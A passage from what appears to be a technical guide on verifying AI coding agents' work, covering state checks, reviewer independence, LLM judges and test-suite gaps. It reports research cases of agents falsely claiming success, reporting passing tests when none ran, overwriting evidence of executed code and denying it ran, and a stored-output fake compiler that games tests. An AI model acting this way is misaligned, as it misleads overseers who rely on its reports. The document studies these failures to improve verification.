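A successful test order makes several of the lower checks unnecessary as proof. If the shop used to charge for delivery and now doesn't, the new rule must have reached it somehow. But the order tests only one basket, and if it fails, the developer still needs the lower checks to find where the change got stuck. Most of them take seconds. How far up the table a developer needs to go depends on the claim. The fourth row is enough to support "the fix is in the pull request", but not "customers now get free delivery".

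### Three changes that did not arrive

Yang and colleagues, who studied the false claims in SWE-chat, describe three cases in which a developer could have found real evidence of success and still have been wrong to accept the claim.

In the first case, an agent had to resolve conflicts between a pull request and the main version. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." But the pull request came from a fork, a contributor's own copy of the repository, and the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main repository. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent then pushed again using the pull request's branch name, but still to the main repository, so the pull request did not change. Finally, the agent added the fork as a destination and pushed there, after which the pull request pointed to the right commit and had no conflicts.

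Both misdirected pushes delivered the commit to a server, so a check for only that would have passed both times. The fourth query in the table, which reads the newest commit of the pull request, would have failed both times and passed only after the commit reached the pull request.

In the second case, an agent pushed a correction to a project's release process and told the user that it was "already on that PR." The pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent created the correction. A branch can still receive commits after its pull request has merged, but they do not enter the main version unless someone merges them as well. The fix was therefore on the branch but not in the merged code, and someone who relied on the report could have published a release without it. Checking whether the pull request was open or merged would have revealed the problem, but comparing branch names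 would not have.

The third agent pushed a fix and reported that the production system was "deployed and healthy." A health check had passed, but its result listed an older commit. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started. A health check normally shows that a service responds, and the old version did. To support the agent's claim, the check also needed to compare the running commit with the new one.

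Only 12 of the 339 false claims that Yang and colleagues found, including the second and third cases, credited work or results to the wrong state of the code. But this count may miss many such errors, because users have little reason to challenge a claim when the service is healthy.

### How state checks go wrong

A check can pass without testing anything. According to the manual for CMake's *ctest*, a program that runs tests, a run whose filters exclude every test fails only if the user adds the option `--no-tests=error`. Wojniak (2015), in *Add command line flag to force ctest to exit with non-zero code*, complained that the program printed "No tests were found" and still exited with zero. More than ten years later, as Evdokimova recounts, a Copilot agent tried to run a test using a name that matched nothing. No tests ran, the exit code was zero, and the agent told the user that all tests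 passed. The maintainers of the tool that connected Copilot to ctest then fixed the problem.

Empty output is just as ambiguous. A reply in *Agent terminal runs commands but shows no output*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, explains that if someone has moved or renamed the project folder, the agent's terminal can fail without an error, returning no output and exit code zero. `git status --short` also prints nothing when a repository has no uncommitted changes, so its result in the broken terminal would look the same as in a clean repository.

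The remedy is to require positive evidence, such as a test count above zero or the expected commit hash. If that evidence is missing, the check should return neither a pass nor a fail. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, leaves a result unresolved when it cannot collect the evidence, unless it has already established harm by other means. It also helps to test the check on a case that should fail. The developer of the browser experiment had written a script to confirm that a certain pattern of clicks marked the failed runs, but the script examined only failed runs, so it could only print 100%.

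Caches can also make a check give the wrong result. To save time, build tools such as Gradle and Maven reuse an earlier result if the files have not changed. This is usually correct, but if the tool reports that a component is "up to date" just after an agent supposedly changed it, the change may not be there. On the public site, a cache can return a page from before the deployment, so a correct change appears to have failed. In both cases the result is real but out of date, which the checker can detect by comparing its timestamp with the time of the last edit or by checking its commit hash.

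### Checking the wrong copy

Software often exists in several copies, and checking one reveals little about the others. A fix can work on a developer's laptop or a test server and be absent from the production system. Deletions are especially hard to verify because a checker has to look everywhere the file might be, whereas finding one copy is enough to prove that it still exists.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a deletion that failed in this way. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to provoke failures in AI agents that had email accounts, chat and control of their own virtual machines. One researcher emailed a fictional password to Ash, an agent owned by someone else, and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After repeated requests and two confirmations from the researcher, it reset the email program on its own machine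 and announced, "Email account RESET completed."

The agent claimed that the secret was gone, but its owner opened the mailbox on Proton Mail's website and found the email still there. The reset had affected only the local setup, so anyone with access to the mailbox could still read the password. The agent had also lost its access to email, which the owner had to reinstall by hand. Someone checking only the agent's machine would have found no email and concluded that it had been deleted, so refuting the claim required checking Proton Mail's server.

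Shapira and colleagues report several cases in which agents said they had completed a task but the state of the system showed they had not. They were looking for vulnerabilities and did not try to measure how often such failures occur. Even deleting an email from the provider's server may not remove every copy, since backups and the recipient's mailbox could still hold it. A developer who asks for a deletion therefore has to specify, before the work begins, which locations it must cover.

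### Effects that arrive late or go unrecorded

Many changes take effect some time after the command that requests them, so a check that runs too early can reject good work or accept bad work. In the deployment that Yang and colleagues describe, the old process was still answering while the new build waited to start. A harness can handle this by checking repeatedly for the new commit, up to a deadline that allows for a normal start. It should not just wait a few seconds and check whether the service is healthy.

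A crash creates the opposite problem, where the work is done but not recorded. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of a program that asks a code host to merge a change, then crashes after the merge but before recording it. A replacement that relies on the records will request the merge again. Requesting a merge twice may do little harm, but the same mistake with a payment would be harmful.

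The monograph recommends reading the external system's state before deciding how to continue, which it calls reconciliation. It also recommends attaching the same identifier to every attempt at the same piece of work, so that the receiving service can detect repeats. When the harness cannot safely establish success or failure, it should record the outcome as unknown instead of guessing. State checks are useful here even if every agent is honest, because the missing record does not result from a false claim.

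### When the final state hides what happened

Some requirements concern the process as well as the result. A company may want its agent to produce a correct sales table without running untrusted code. Inspecting the table cannot reveal whether the agent ran such code, and inspecting the files it left behind may not either.

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by exploiting how Python finds its standard modules, the ready-made components that programs load. Python may look in the current folder first, so a planted file with the same name as a standard module runs in its place. If the planted file passes everything on to the real module, the program works normally. The researchers put such a file into the workspaces of 15 models and gave each model a routine data task. The planted code was harmless and only left a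 marker file behind.

The code ran in 62 of 90 trials. In 49 of those 62, the agent's final report did not mention the security problem. Three reports denied that the code had run, although in one of those trials the logs showed 19 executions. In 10 trials the agent deleted or overwrote the marker, so someone who inspected only the files left at the end could have missed what had happened. The researchers could reconstruct the events because a monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every file created, changed, deleted or renamed.

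The final state can also mislead in the other direction. In one trial, the planted code never ran, but the agent saved its own report under the marker's name. Checking only that the file existed would have wrongly counted this as an attack.

The harness's own trajectory would not always reveal such events, because in this experiment an ordinary Python command could run the planted file without naming it. Checking a requirement such as "the agent never touched customer records" therefore takes a log from the system that holds the records, stored where the agent cannot edit it. V³AST-Bench similarly counts harm an agent causes even if the agent later restores the original state.

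### What a checker can change and what it can know

A checker needs to read everything its condition concerns, but it should not be able to change any of it. If it creates a missing file while checking, it will pass work that the agent did not do, and a mistaken command could damage the system. *StateAct* blocks its checker from using the file editor but leaves it a command line, which can also change files. A read-only database account is stricter. The check in the shop example needs write access to place its test order, so the shop would need a test account whose orders never reach the warehouse.

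A checker that can read the relevant state still needs a way to determine what the correct result is. *StateAct* completed 29 of 108 long desktop tasks perfectly with its checker and 25 without it. In its final verdicts, the checker rejected nine results, eight of which were flawed, but it accepted 68 of the 76 flawed results that reached it.

Only 14 of those 68 had the kind of fault the checker was designed to find, such as a missing file or a result saved in the wrong place. Most of the others contained wrong values or came from errors of reasoning. The checker had the text of the task but no list of correct values, so it had to work them out from the same sources as the agent, and it tended to interpret those sources in the same way. A checker can easily confirm that a calendar has the right number of events if someone has written down that there should be 14. Without that number, if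 the checker misreads the source in the same way as the agent, it will expect the same wrong number and find it in the calendar.

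## What makes a verifier independent

A verifier is independent when its evidence, assumptions and control do not come from whoever did the work. The *StateAct* checker was only partly independent, because it gathered its own evidence but shared the agent's assumptions.

### From separate organisations to separate errors

Engineers wrote rules for independent verification long before AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that IEEE 1012, the engineering association's standard for verification and validation, treats verification as independent only if the organisation doing it is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. NASA's software handbook names the same three properties. Technical independence means that the checkers form their own understanding of the system and did not build it. Managerial independence means that the developers' managers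 do not decide what the checkers examine, and financial independence means that those managers cannot end the checks by withdrawing funding.

These rules apply quite well to coding agents. If an agent launches its own reviewer, writes the reviewer's instructions and decides how long it may run, the reviewer has no managerial or financial independence, even if it is another company's model.

But Ghanem points out that two organisations can satisfy all three conditions and still license the same AI model, and so share its blind spots. When AI is involved, it helps to divide independence into five properties.

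| Property | What it requires | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | The verifier makes its own observations | A reviewer reads the agent's summary of a test run and never runs the tests |
| Separate context | The verifier has not seen the conversation that produced the work | A reviewer has already read the agent's argument that the database tables will exist |
| Separate model | A different AI model, a person or an ordinary program does the checking | The agent and the reviewer believe the same wrong rule about a library |
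| Separate specification | The requirement comes from outside the work | A reviewer infers what the code should do from the code |
| Separate control | The worker cannot alter, skip or overrule the check | The agent edits the test that fails |

A verifier can be independent in one respect but not in others. A new session of the same model has a separate context but the same training. A test suite works very differently from a language model, but it offers little protection if the agent can rewrite it.

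### Programs that failed together

The classic evidence that separate work can contain the same errors comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs every version, and the majority answer is used. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together on only one input in a million. Some engineers also proposed testing without known correct answers, by running two versions on many inputs and assuming that matching outputs are right. A developer who merges a change because two AI models approved it makes a similar assumption.

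In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

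The programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If program *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ and the failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

If the programs had failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson observed, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs in a million. Two or more actually failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

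About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with the program's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a line with the reference point in the middle. Shared teaching does not explain the common faults, since every one in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They also suggest that compilers and tests catch individual slips, so the remaining faults are disproportionately shared misconceptions. If so, someone who reviews code after the tests have passed is looking for the kind of fault they are most likely to share.

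The experiment covered one problem, the programs had at most about a thousand lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation implies, not that it is useless. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the independence assumption for systems that must almost never fail.

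Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the language or the vendor often made no difference. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

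The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them, so the programs gave the wrong answer.

Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues had every possible group of three programs vote, the average fell from 387 failures per million for single programs to 131 for groups. Much of this drop came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been about 173. The worst groups failed 419 times, because voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three members share.

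### What a second reviewer adds

The same arithmetic applies to reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of the faults in a set of changes. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If their misses tend to coincide, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where *p* is the miss rate of each reviewer and ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that the misses are unrelated, and 1 means that both reviewers miss exactly the same faults. With a correlation of 0.5, they jointly miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%. Out of 100 faults, the first reviewer misses 20. An independent second reviewer would catch 16 of those, but the correlated one catches only eight.

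Reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never communicate and have different training. Suppose half the faults are easy and neither reviewer ever misses them, while each reviewer misses 40% of the hard ones, or 20% of all faults. Even if each reviewer misses hard faults at random, both will miss 16% of them, which is 8% of all faults. If their misses were independent across all faults, both would miss only 4%. Ghanem credits this insight to Eckhardt and Lee and applies it to a builder and its verifier. If a reviewer overlooks mistakes in the same situations where the agent makes them, more faults get through than you would expect from their separate error rates.

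Ghanem also proposes measuring this by planting faults that do not come from the agent and comparing the reviewer's miss rate on them with its miss rate on the agent's own faults. A reviewer that misses 10% of the planted faults and 30% of the agent's is three times as likely to miss the faults it is there to catch. The comparison is fair only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange. Ghanem claims that AI systems that build, defend and test software will fail together if they come from the same source, but this is still a hypothesis.

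### Same conversation, fresh session or different model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how to choose an AI reviewer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each, 150 in all. In each of 900 review sessions, the reviewer was Claude in the conversation that had produced the work, Claude in a new session, or one of three models from Google and OpenAI.

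Song scored the reviews with F1, a single measure that is high only when precision (the share of reported faults that are real) and recall (the share of real faults that the reviewer reports) are both high. Claude scored 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in a fresh session. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside model, scored 24.0%. None of these scores differed significantly from that of the fresh Claude session. A second round of review in the original conversation did significantly worse, at 21.7%.

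The scores hide a difference in which errors each reviewer found. In one run, a fresh Claude session and GPT-5.4 both reviewed the work without seeing the original request:

| | GPT-5.4 found it | GPT-5.4 missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude found it | 35 | 21 |
| Claude missed it | 29 | 65 |

Of the 85 errors that at least one of the two models found, both found 35 (41.2%). If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 errors, but both missed 65. The correlation was about 0.31, so the models were far from being either independent or interchangeable.

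A Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session together found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh Claude sessions found 42.7%. The mixed pair may have done better simply because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. On the 29 items where Song could make the comparison, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, which was not a significant difference. The overlap in findings supports using different models somewhat better. Pairs of fresh Claude sessions shared 52% of their findings on average, and pairs of one Claude and one GPT-5.4 session shared 46%. The original conversation and a fresh one shared 60%, so changing the context seems to have had little effect on which errors Claude found.

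For code alone, the fresh Claude session did best, with an F1 of 40.7% against 37.2% for GPT-5.4. It found slightly fewer of the planted errors but raised fewer false alarms. The outside models did better on tutorials, but about 9% of their false alarms came from gaps or biases in their own knowledge, most often when they insisted that a real tool or feature did not exist.

These results are tentative. A program matched the findings to the planted errors by line number and keywords, and nobody checked its accuracy by hand. Most of Claude's reviews in the run above were in English while the descriptions of the errors were in Korean, so the program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. Fresh Claude sessions found 56, 37 and 29 errors in three runs, so the result of any single pairing depends a lot on chance. Song also excluded one run of same-conversation reviews because he could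 not confirm that its records were unedited model output.

Other research suggests that changing the model gives only limited independence. Song cites a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Ghanem cites work by Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors become more alike as models become more capable.

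### Whether models favour their own work

A model that reviews its own work could miss a fault because it lacks the knowledge to spot it, or rate the work too highly because the work is its own. Researchers call the second problem self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that language models can recognise their own texts and tend to rate them more highly. Xu and colleagues (2024) found that the bias grows when a model repeatedly revises its own output.

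In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) looked for the same bias in tasks where a program could establish the right answer. A model wrote a text that broke an instruction, such as one to use only capital letters. The program confirmed the error and that a small edit would fix it. That model then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a different model decided on the same edit in a new conversation.

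Across 85 texts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the correct edits, while other models rejected 20.4%. A model biased toward its own text would have rejected more. The 95% confidence interval for the 5.1-point difference ranges from the writers rejecting 12.9 points fewer to 2.7 points more, so the difference may be due to chance, but a large self-preference is unlikely in this setting. The test used small, older models, and the comparison models' rejection rates ranged from 9% to 44%.

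These findings are compatible. Deciding which of two essays is better leaves plenty of room for taste, while deciding whether a text is in capital letters leaves almost none. Code review is somewhere in between. A team can therefore reduce the room for self-preference by asking a reviewer whether the code meets a specific condition instead of whether it is good. This doesn't help with faults that neither the author nor the reviewer recognises.

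### Reviewers that reject correct code

A reviewer can be too strict as well as too lenient. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found a strong tendency for models to be too strict. They took more than 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked five models whether the code met the written requirement. The models could not run any code.

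The five models rejected between 22.5% and 91.9% of the correct solutions, depending on the model, the tasks and the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest, rejected between 26% and 62%. The rates were usually highest on MBPP, a collection whose one-sentence task descriptions leave room for objections.

A more demanding prompt often made the verdicts less accurate. On one collection, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct solutions when it only had to answer yes or no, and 73.2% when it also had to explain its objections and propose a fix. The longer prompt prevented four false acceptances but caused 77 more false rejections. Not every model reacted like this, but asking for problems and fixes seems to lead many models to report problems in correct code. In almost half of the false rejections, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an example. In another 14%, it cited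 a requirement that did not exist.

Reviewers whose errors are independent miss fewer faults between them than reviewers whose errors are correlated, but they also block more correct changes. Suppose two reviewers each wrongly reject 25% of correct changes, and an objection from either one blocks the merge. If their errors are independent, they block 1 − 0.75² = 44% of correct changes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they block only 34%. A team that adds reviewers therefore needs a way to dismiss bad objections.

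Jin and Chen suggest treating the reviewer's proposed fix as testable evidence. The harness runs both the original code and the fix, then uses the results to help decide whether the objection was justified. The reviewer in the example from Luo and colleagues similarly disproved the agent's assumption with a run that anyone could repeat. If a reviewer has to supply such a run, the developer no longer has to weigh one model's opinion against another's.

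### Checking code against itself

Zietsman (2026) raises a more fundamental objection to AI review. A reviewer that receives only the code can check whether the code is consistent with itself, but not whether it does what the developer wanted. Using another company's model does not help, because that model does not know what the developer wanted either.

Suppose the online shop from the deployment example wants to offer free delivery on orders over €50 before discounts, but the agent applies the limit after discounts. The code is tidy, and the rule is sensible and used by many shops, so a reviewer who has not seen this shop's policy has no reason to object.

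Zietsman tested the argument in three small experiments with five faulty Python functions each. AI reviewers examined each function five times without a specification. In the first experiment, the functions contained textbook errors, such as a wrong rule for leap years, and Claude found all of them every time. This refutes the strongest version of the argument. Claude could find the leap-year error because its general knowledge of calendars served as a specification.

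In the second experiment, each error in the code broke a rule specific to a particular profession. Claude found three of the errors every time and a fourth in four of five attempts, often with the help of clues in the code. It never noticed that a function used linear interpolation to estimate interest rates where bond traders use a logarithmic method. In all five reviews of that function, it raised a concern about how the data was sorted but judged the implementation correct.

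The third experiment used four reviewers: Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q, which runs on a version of Claude. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules prescribe for jets and piston aircraft. Only Gemini detected the swap, and it did so every time. All five of Claude's reviews described the swapped values as the official ones. Using a different model was an advantage here, but no reviewer ever detected that another function broke a rule about which medical codes can serve as a main diagnosis.

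Zietsman had also written test scenarios for each function, which inevitably caught every error because he knew where the errors were. The experiments were tiny, and he chose the functions to illustrate his argument. The best evidence for his argument may be an accident during the second experiment. In a first attempt, the comments in the code happened to state the professional rules, so the reviewer could compare the code with them. Zietsman had to remove the comments to test what the reviewer could do without a specification.

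In Song's experiment, by contrast, hiding the original request from GPT-5.4 barely changed its score (32.3% with the request, 32.1% without). Many of the planted errors were false statements or contradictions, which a reviewer can recognise without knowing what the user asked for. A specification matters most for decisions that could reasonably have gone either way, such as the shop's discount rule. Someone has to write down the right answer for these, and it should not be the agent that wrote the code. If that agent misunderstood the discount policy, it would repeat the mistake in the specification, and the code would match.

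A written requirement is not enough either. The models Jin and Chen tested had one and still rejected a great deal of correct code. A reviewer with a written requirement knows what to look for but still has to work out what the code does.

### Who controls the check

Even with good evidence and a good specification, a verifier is of little use if the worker can change its verdict. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a lifecycle in which an agent's report can only mark its work as ready for verification, and the work is complete only when independently observed evidence supports it.

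The monograph also recommends that a verdict never change. If the work fails, the agent submits a corrected version under a new identifier, and that version needs its own verdict. Each verdict records the exact versions of the work and the verifier, and the environment in which the check ran. Otherwise an agent could pass a check, make one more edit, and present the old verdict as if it covered the new code.

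Control includes what each side can read. In Zietsman's third experiment, Gemini opened the specification files on the computer before answering, so he repeated its reviews in a closed environment. Song cannot rule out a similar problem, because GPT-5.4 could read files in its working folder and he has no record of which folder that was. If a coding agent can read the tests used to judge its work, it can write code that passes those tests and little else.

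### Judging success from a transcript

Many teams monitor agents by giving a language model the transcript and asking whether the task succeeded. Advani, who counted false claims of success in customer-service and app tasks, also tested how well such judges detect them. Five models judged 295 customer-service conversations under five prompts, some of which contained a checklist or removed parts of the transcript.

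Advani measured the judges with AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge scored above 0.65 under any prompt. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did no better when given a description of exactly what the task required, scoring 0.63.

Three of the judges rated conversations with confident phrases such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, than conversations in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of what had happened. Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance as a judge improved from 0.58 to 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's closing message, which supports withholding that message from the verifier.

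A much simpler program beat all the judges. It counted words and pairs of words, gave more weight to distinctive ones, and learned from labelled examples which of them accompany false success. It scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If people reviewed the 10% of conversations each method rated most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes using this program and 13% using the best judge.

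But the detector only recognises what false success tends to sound like in one setting, without checking whether the agent succeeded. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.67. Half of the conversations it ranked in the top 10% were false alarms, and rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident tone changed its verdict in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases. On the app tasks, a similar detector reached 0.95 by looking at the sequence of actions, but it only had to separate false claims of success from admitted failures, which a harness can do by reading the agent's status message. Such a detector is useful for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for accepting work.

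The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all more than a year old and far behind current models. None of the tasks involved a code repository. The limit of 0.65 is therefore weak evidence of how well a current model could judge a coding transcript, but any new judge is still worth testing for the same bias toward confident language.

### Comparing each claim with the record

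Yang and colleagues got much better results with a newer model and a narrower question. Their FaithDetector uses GPT-6 Astra to split a work report into individual claims and compare each one with the record of what the agent had done. It looks for the kinds of error the researchers had already found in real reports. For every claim, it returns a verdict, the relevant evidence and a reason.

In the baseline, the same model received the same reports and records with a plain request: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" Both methods were tested on 2,356 human-labelled claims from 409 reports. The results use macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, so a method can't score well by approving everything.

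| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Share of unfaithful claims found | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 90.93% | 78.75% |

Of the roughly 480 unfaithful claims, FaithDetector missed about 60 and the plain request about 190. Both used the same model and the same record, so access to evidence cannot explain the difference. FaithDetector did better because it went through the report claim by claim with a list of typical errors. In one case, an agent had reported that a list used "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught the discrepancy, and the plain request missed it.

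The researchers developed the list of errors and tested the detector on different sessions from the same public collection, so the detector may do less well on reports from other settings. They also excluded claims that the humans could not settle from the record, which are probably the hardest.

FaithDetector's F1 for unfaithful claims was 89%, while the best reviewer in Song's experiment reached 32% at finding planted errors. The models and materials differ too much for a direct comparison, and the tasks also differ greatly in difficulty. To judge the claim "all 225 tests passed", a verifier needs only the claim and the test output, and it has both. Judging whether the code is correct requires knowing what the code should do and working out how it will behave on untested inputs. Advani's judges also had a transcript, but they had to decide whether the whole task had succeeded, which the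 transcript may not show.

A faithful report can therefore describe bad work. "I changed the delivery rule and did not test it" is faithful even if the rule is wrong. FaithDetector would accept the statement, and a developer who reads it at least knows that the rule still needs testing.

A log can also lack the evidence needed to check a claim. In one report, an agent claimed that the command `npm install` had created `package-lock.json`. The log showed that the file did not exist beforehand and that the command had succeeded, but the agent never looked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. FaithDetector rejected it because nothing in the log confirmed it. A verifier with access to the folder could have checked whether the file was there.

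## When the tests pass and the work is still wrong

A verifier that can run the code has better evidence than one that can only read it, and the usual way to run it is with a test suite. A pass shows that this version of the code met the suite's assertions about expected results on the tested inputs. The code can still fail on untested inputs, and the assertions can differ from what the user needs.

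### A refund rule that no test covers

Republic World's *AI-Generated Code Has a Testing Problem. Here's How to Address It* gives the example of a business that requires a manager's approval for refunds above $500. Suppose an agent writes three tests and a refund function that simply sends the money. In the tests, a clerk refunds $20, a clerk refunds $450, and a manager refunds $800. All three pass, but a clerk can also refund $800 without a manager's approval.

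Developers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests. Coverage here is 100% because the tests run every line in the function, and the missing approval check has no lines to count. Otterson (2026) explains in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* that coverage records which lines ran, not whether the tests verified anything about their behaviour.

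The missing test takes a minute to write once somebody thinks of it, but deciding what it should assert can take longer. Does a refund of exactly $500 need approval? What about two refunds of $300 on the same order? As with the online shop's discount rule, the answers have to come from someone who knows the policy. A test oracle is whatever tells a tester the correct result, and the difficulty of finding one is called the oracle problem.

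### Fixes that only stop the crash

Some requirements can be checked without knowing the business. Almost no program is supposed to crash, so a crash is an easy test oracle, and security researchers use it a lot. They often report a bug with a proof of concept, an input that makes the program crash. The obvious way to test a repair is to run that input again.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, compared this check with a stricter one on 112 real bugs from 84 open-source projects. The stricter check also ran, after the agent had finished, the tests that the projects' developers had added when they fixed each bug. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of three models, stopped the crash for 90.2% of the bugs but passed the developers' tests for only 60.7%. Of its 101 patches that stopped the crash, 33 failed those tests. The projects' older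 tests could not have exposed most of these failures, since 94.6% of the model's patches passed them.

One of the bugs was in PHP's `range()` function, which builds a list of numbers or letters between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because PHP treated the empty list as text. A cautious programmer might make the function raise an error unless both endpoints are text. This stops the crash and passes the older tests, but it rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept by converting the text to a number. The developers' new test checks that call, so this repair fails the test.

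*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with different methods. The researchers gave 11 agents 213 repair tasks in C and C++, then tested the patched programs on additional crashing inputs and compared their behaviour on harmless inputs with that of a correct repair. The top three agents passed more than 97% of the original crash checks, but 75% to 82% when the patches had to handle several crashing inputs safely, and about half when harmless inputs also had to work. Shen and colleagues chose bugs whose cause lay outside the functions listed in the crash report, so ordinary security bugs may be easier to fix.

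One bug in an older benchmark was in mruby, a compact version of the Ruby language. Its compiler should pack a function's arguments into a list when there are too many, but because of a wrong constant, it sometimes didn't. The component that runs the program then read an ordinary value as if it were a list. The agent added a check where the program crashed but didn't fix the compiler. Similar operations could still read the wrong memory. If the first argument was a list, the program treated it as the whole set of arguments and calculated a wrong answer without any error, so the repair made the fault harder to detect for those inputs.

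Le and colleagues warn that some of the developers' tests may also be incomplete or too narrow, so a few of the 33 failing patches may have been acceptable. But the `range()` and mruby cases show that clearly wrong repairs can pass a crash check.

### Features that fail in combination

Larger programs create another gap, because nobody can test every combination of features. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured it on 30 tasks in which agents built whole programs, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. Agents received a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which exercised a single feature. Hidden tests then combined those features without adding new requirements. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a hidden test does both at once. The measure is

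Δ = s_visible − s_hidden

where each *s* is the share of tests that the program passes.

Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The gap tended to be wider for larger programs. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a weak predictor of the gap on any particular project.

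Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", but they found that deliberate exploits were rare. In one, an agent submitted a "compiler" that had stored the expected outputs of the visible tests, and it passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. More often, an agent had built features that worked separately but did not share information. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a join. Combining features is also harder than building them one at a time, so an agent that never cheats can still have a large gap.

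A harness that keeps whichever version passes the most tests can discard the better program. Earlier in the run that produced the fake compiler, the agent had written a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the run kept the fake because it passed more of the visible tests.

Even a large, well-established test suite can leave out a whole type of requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 built a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision. The compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs, but only 83.3% of Zhao and colleagues' hidden tests. Most of the failures were on invalid programs it should have rejected, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The standard suite checks only that valid programs run correctly. The refund tests have the same weakness, since they check that permitted refunds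 succeed but not that forbidden ones fail.

### When maintainers review patches that passed

A person who knows the project can look for problems that no test covers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compared such reviews with test results in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project, from three of those projects.

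The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues without being told whether a person or a model had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR included the other 31 to see whether the tests had rejected good work. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of those, so a rejection does not prove that a patch is bad.

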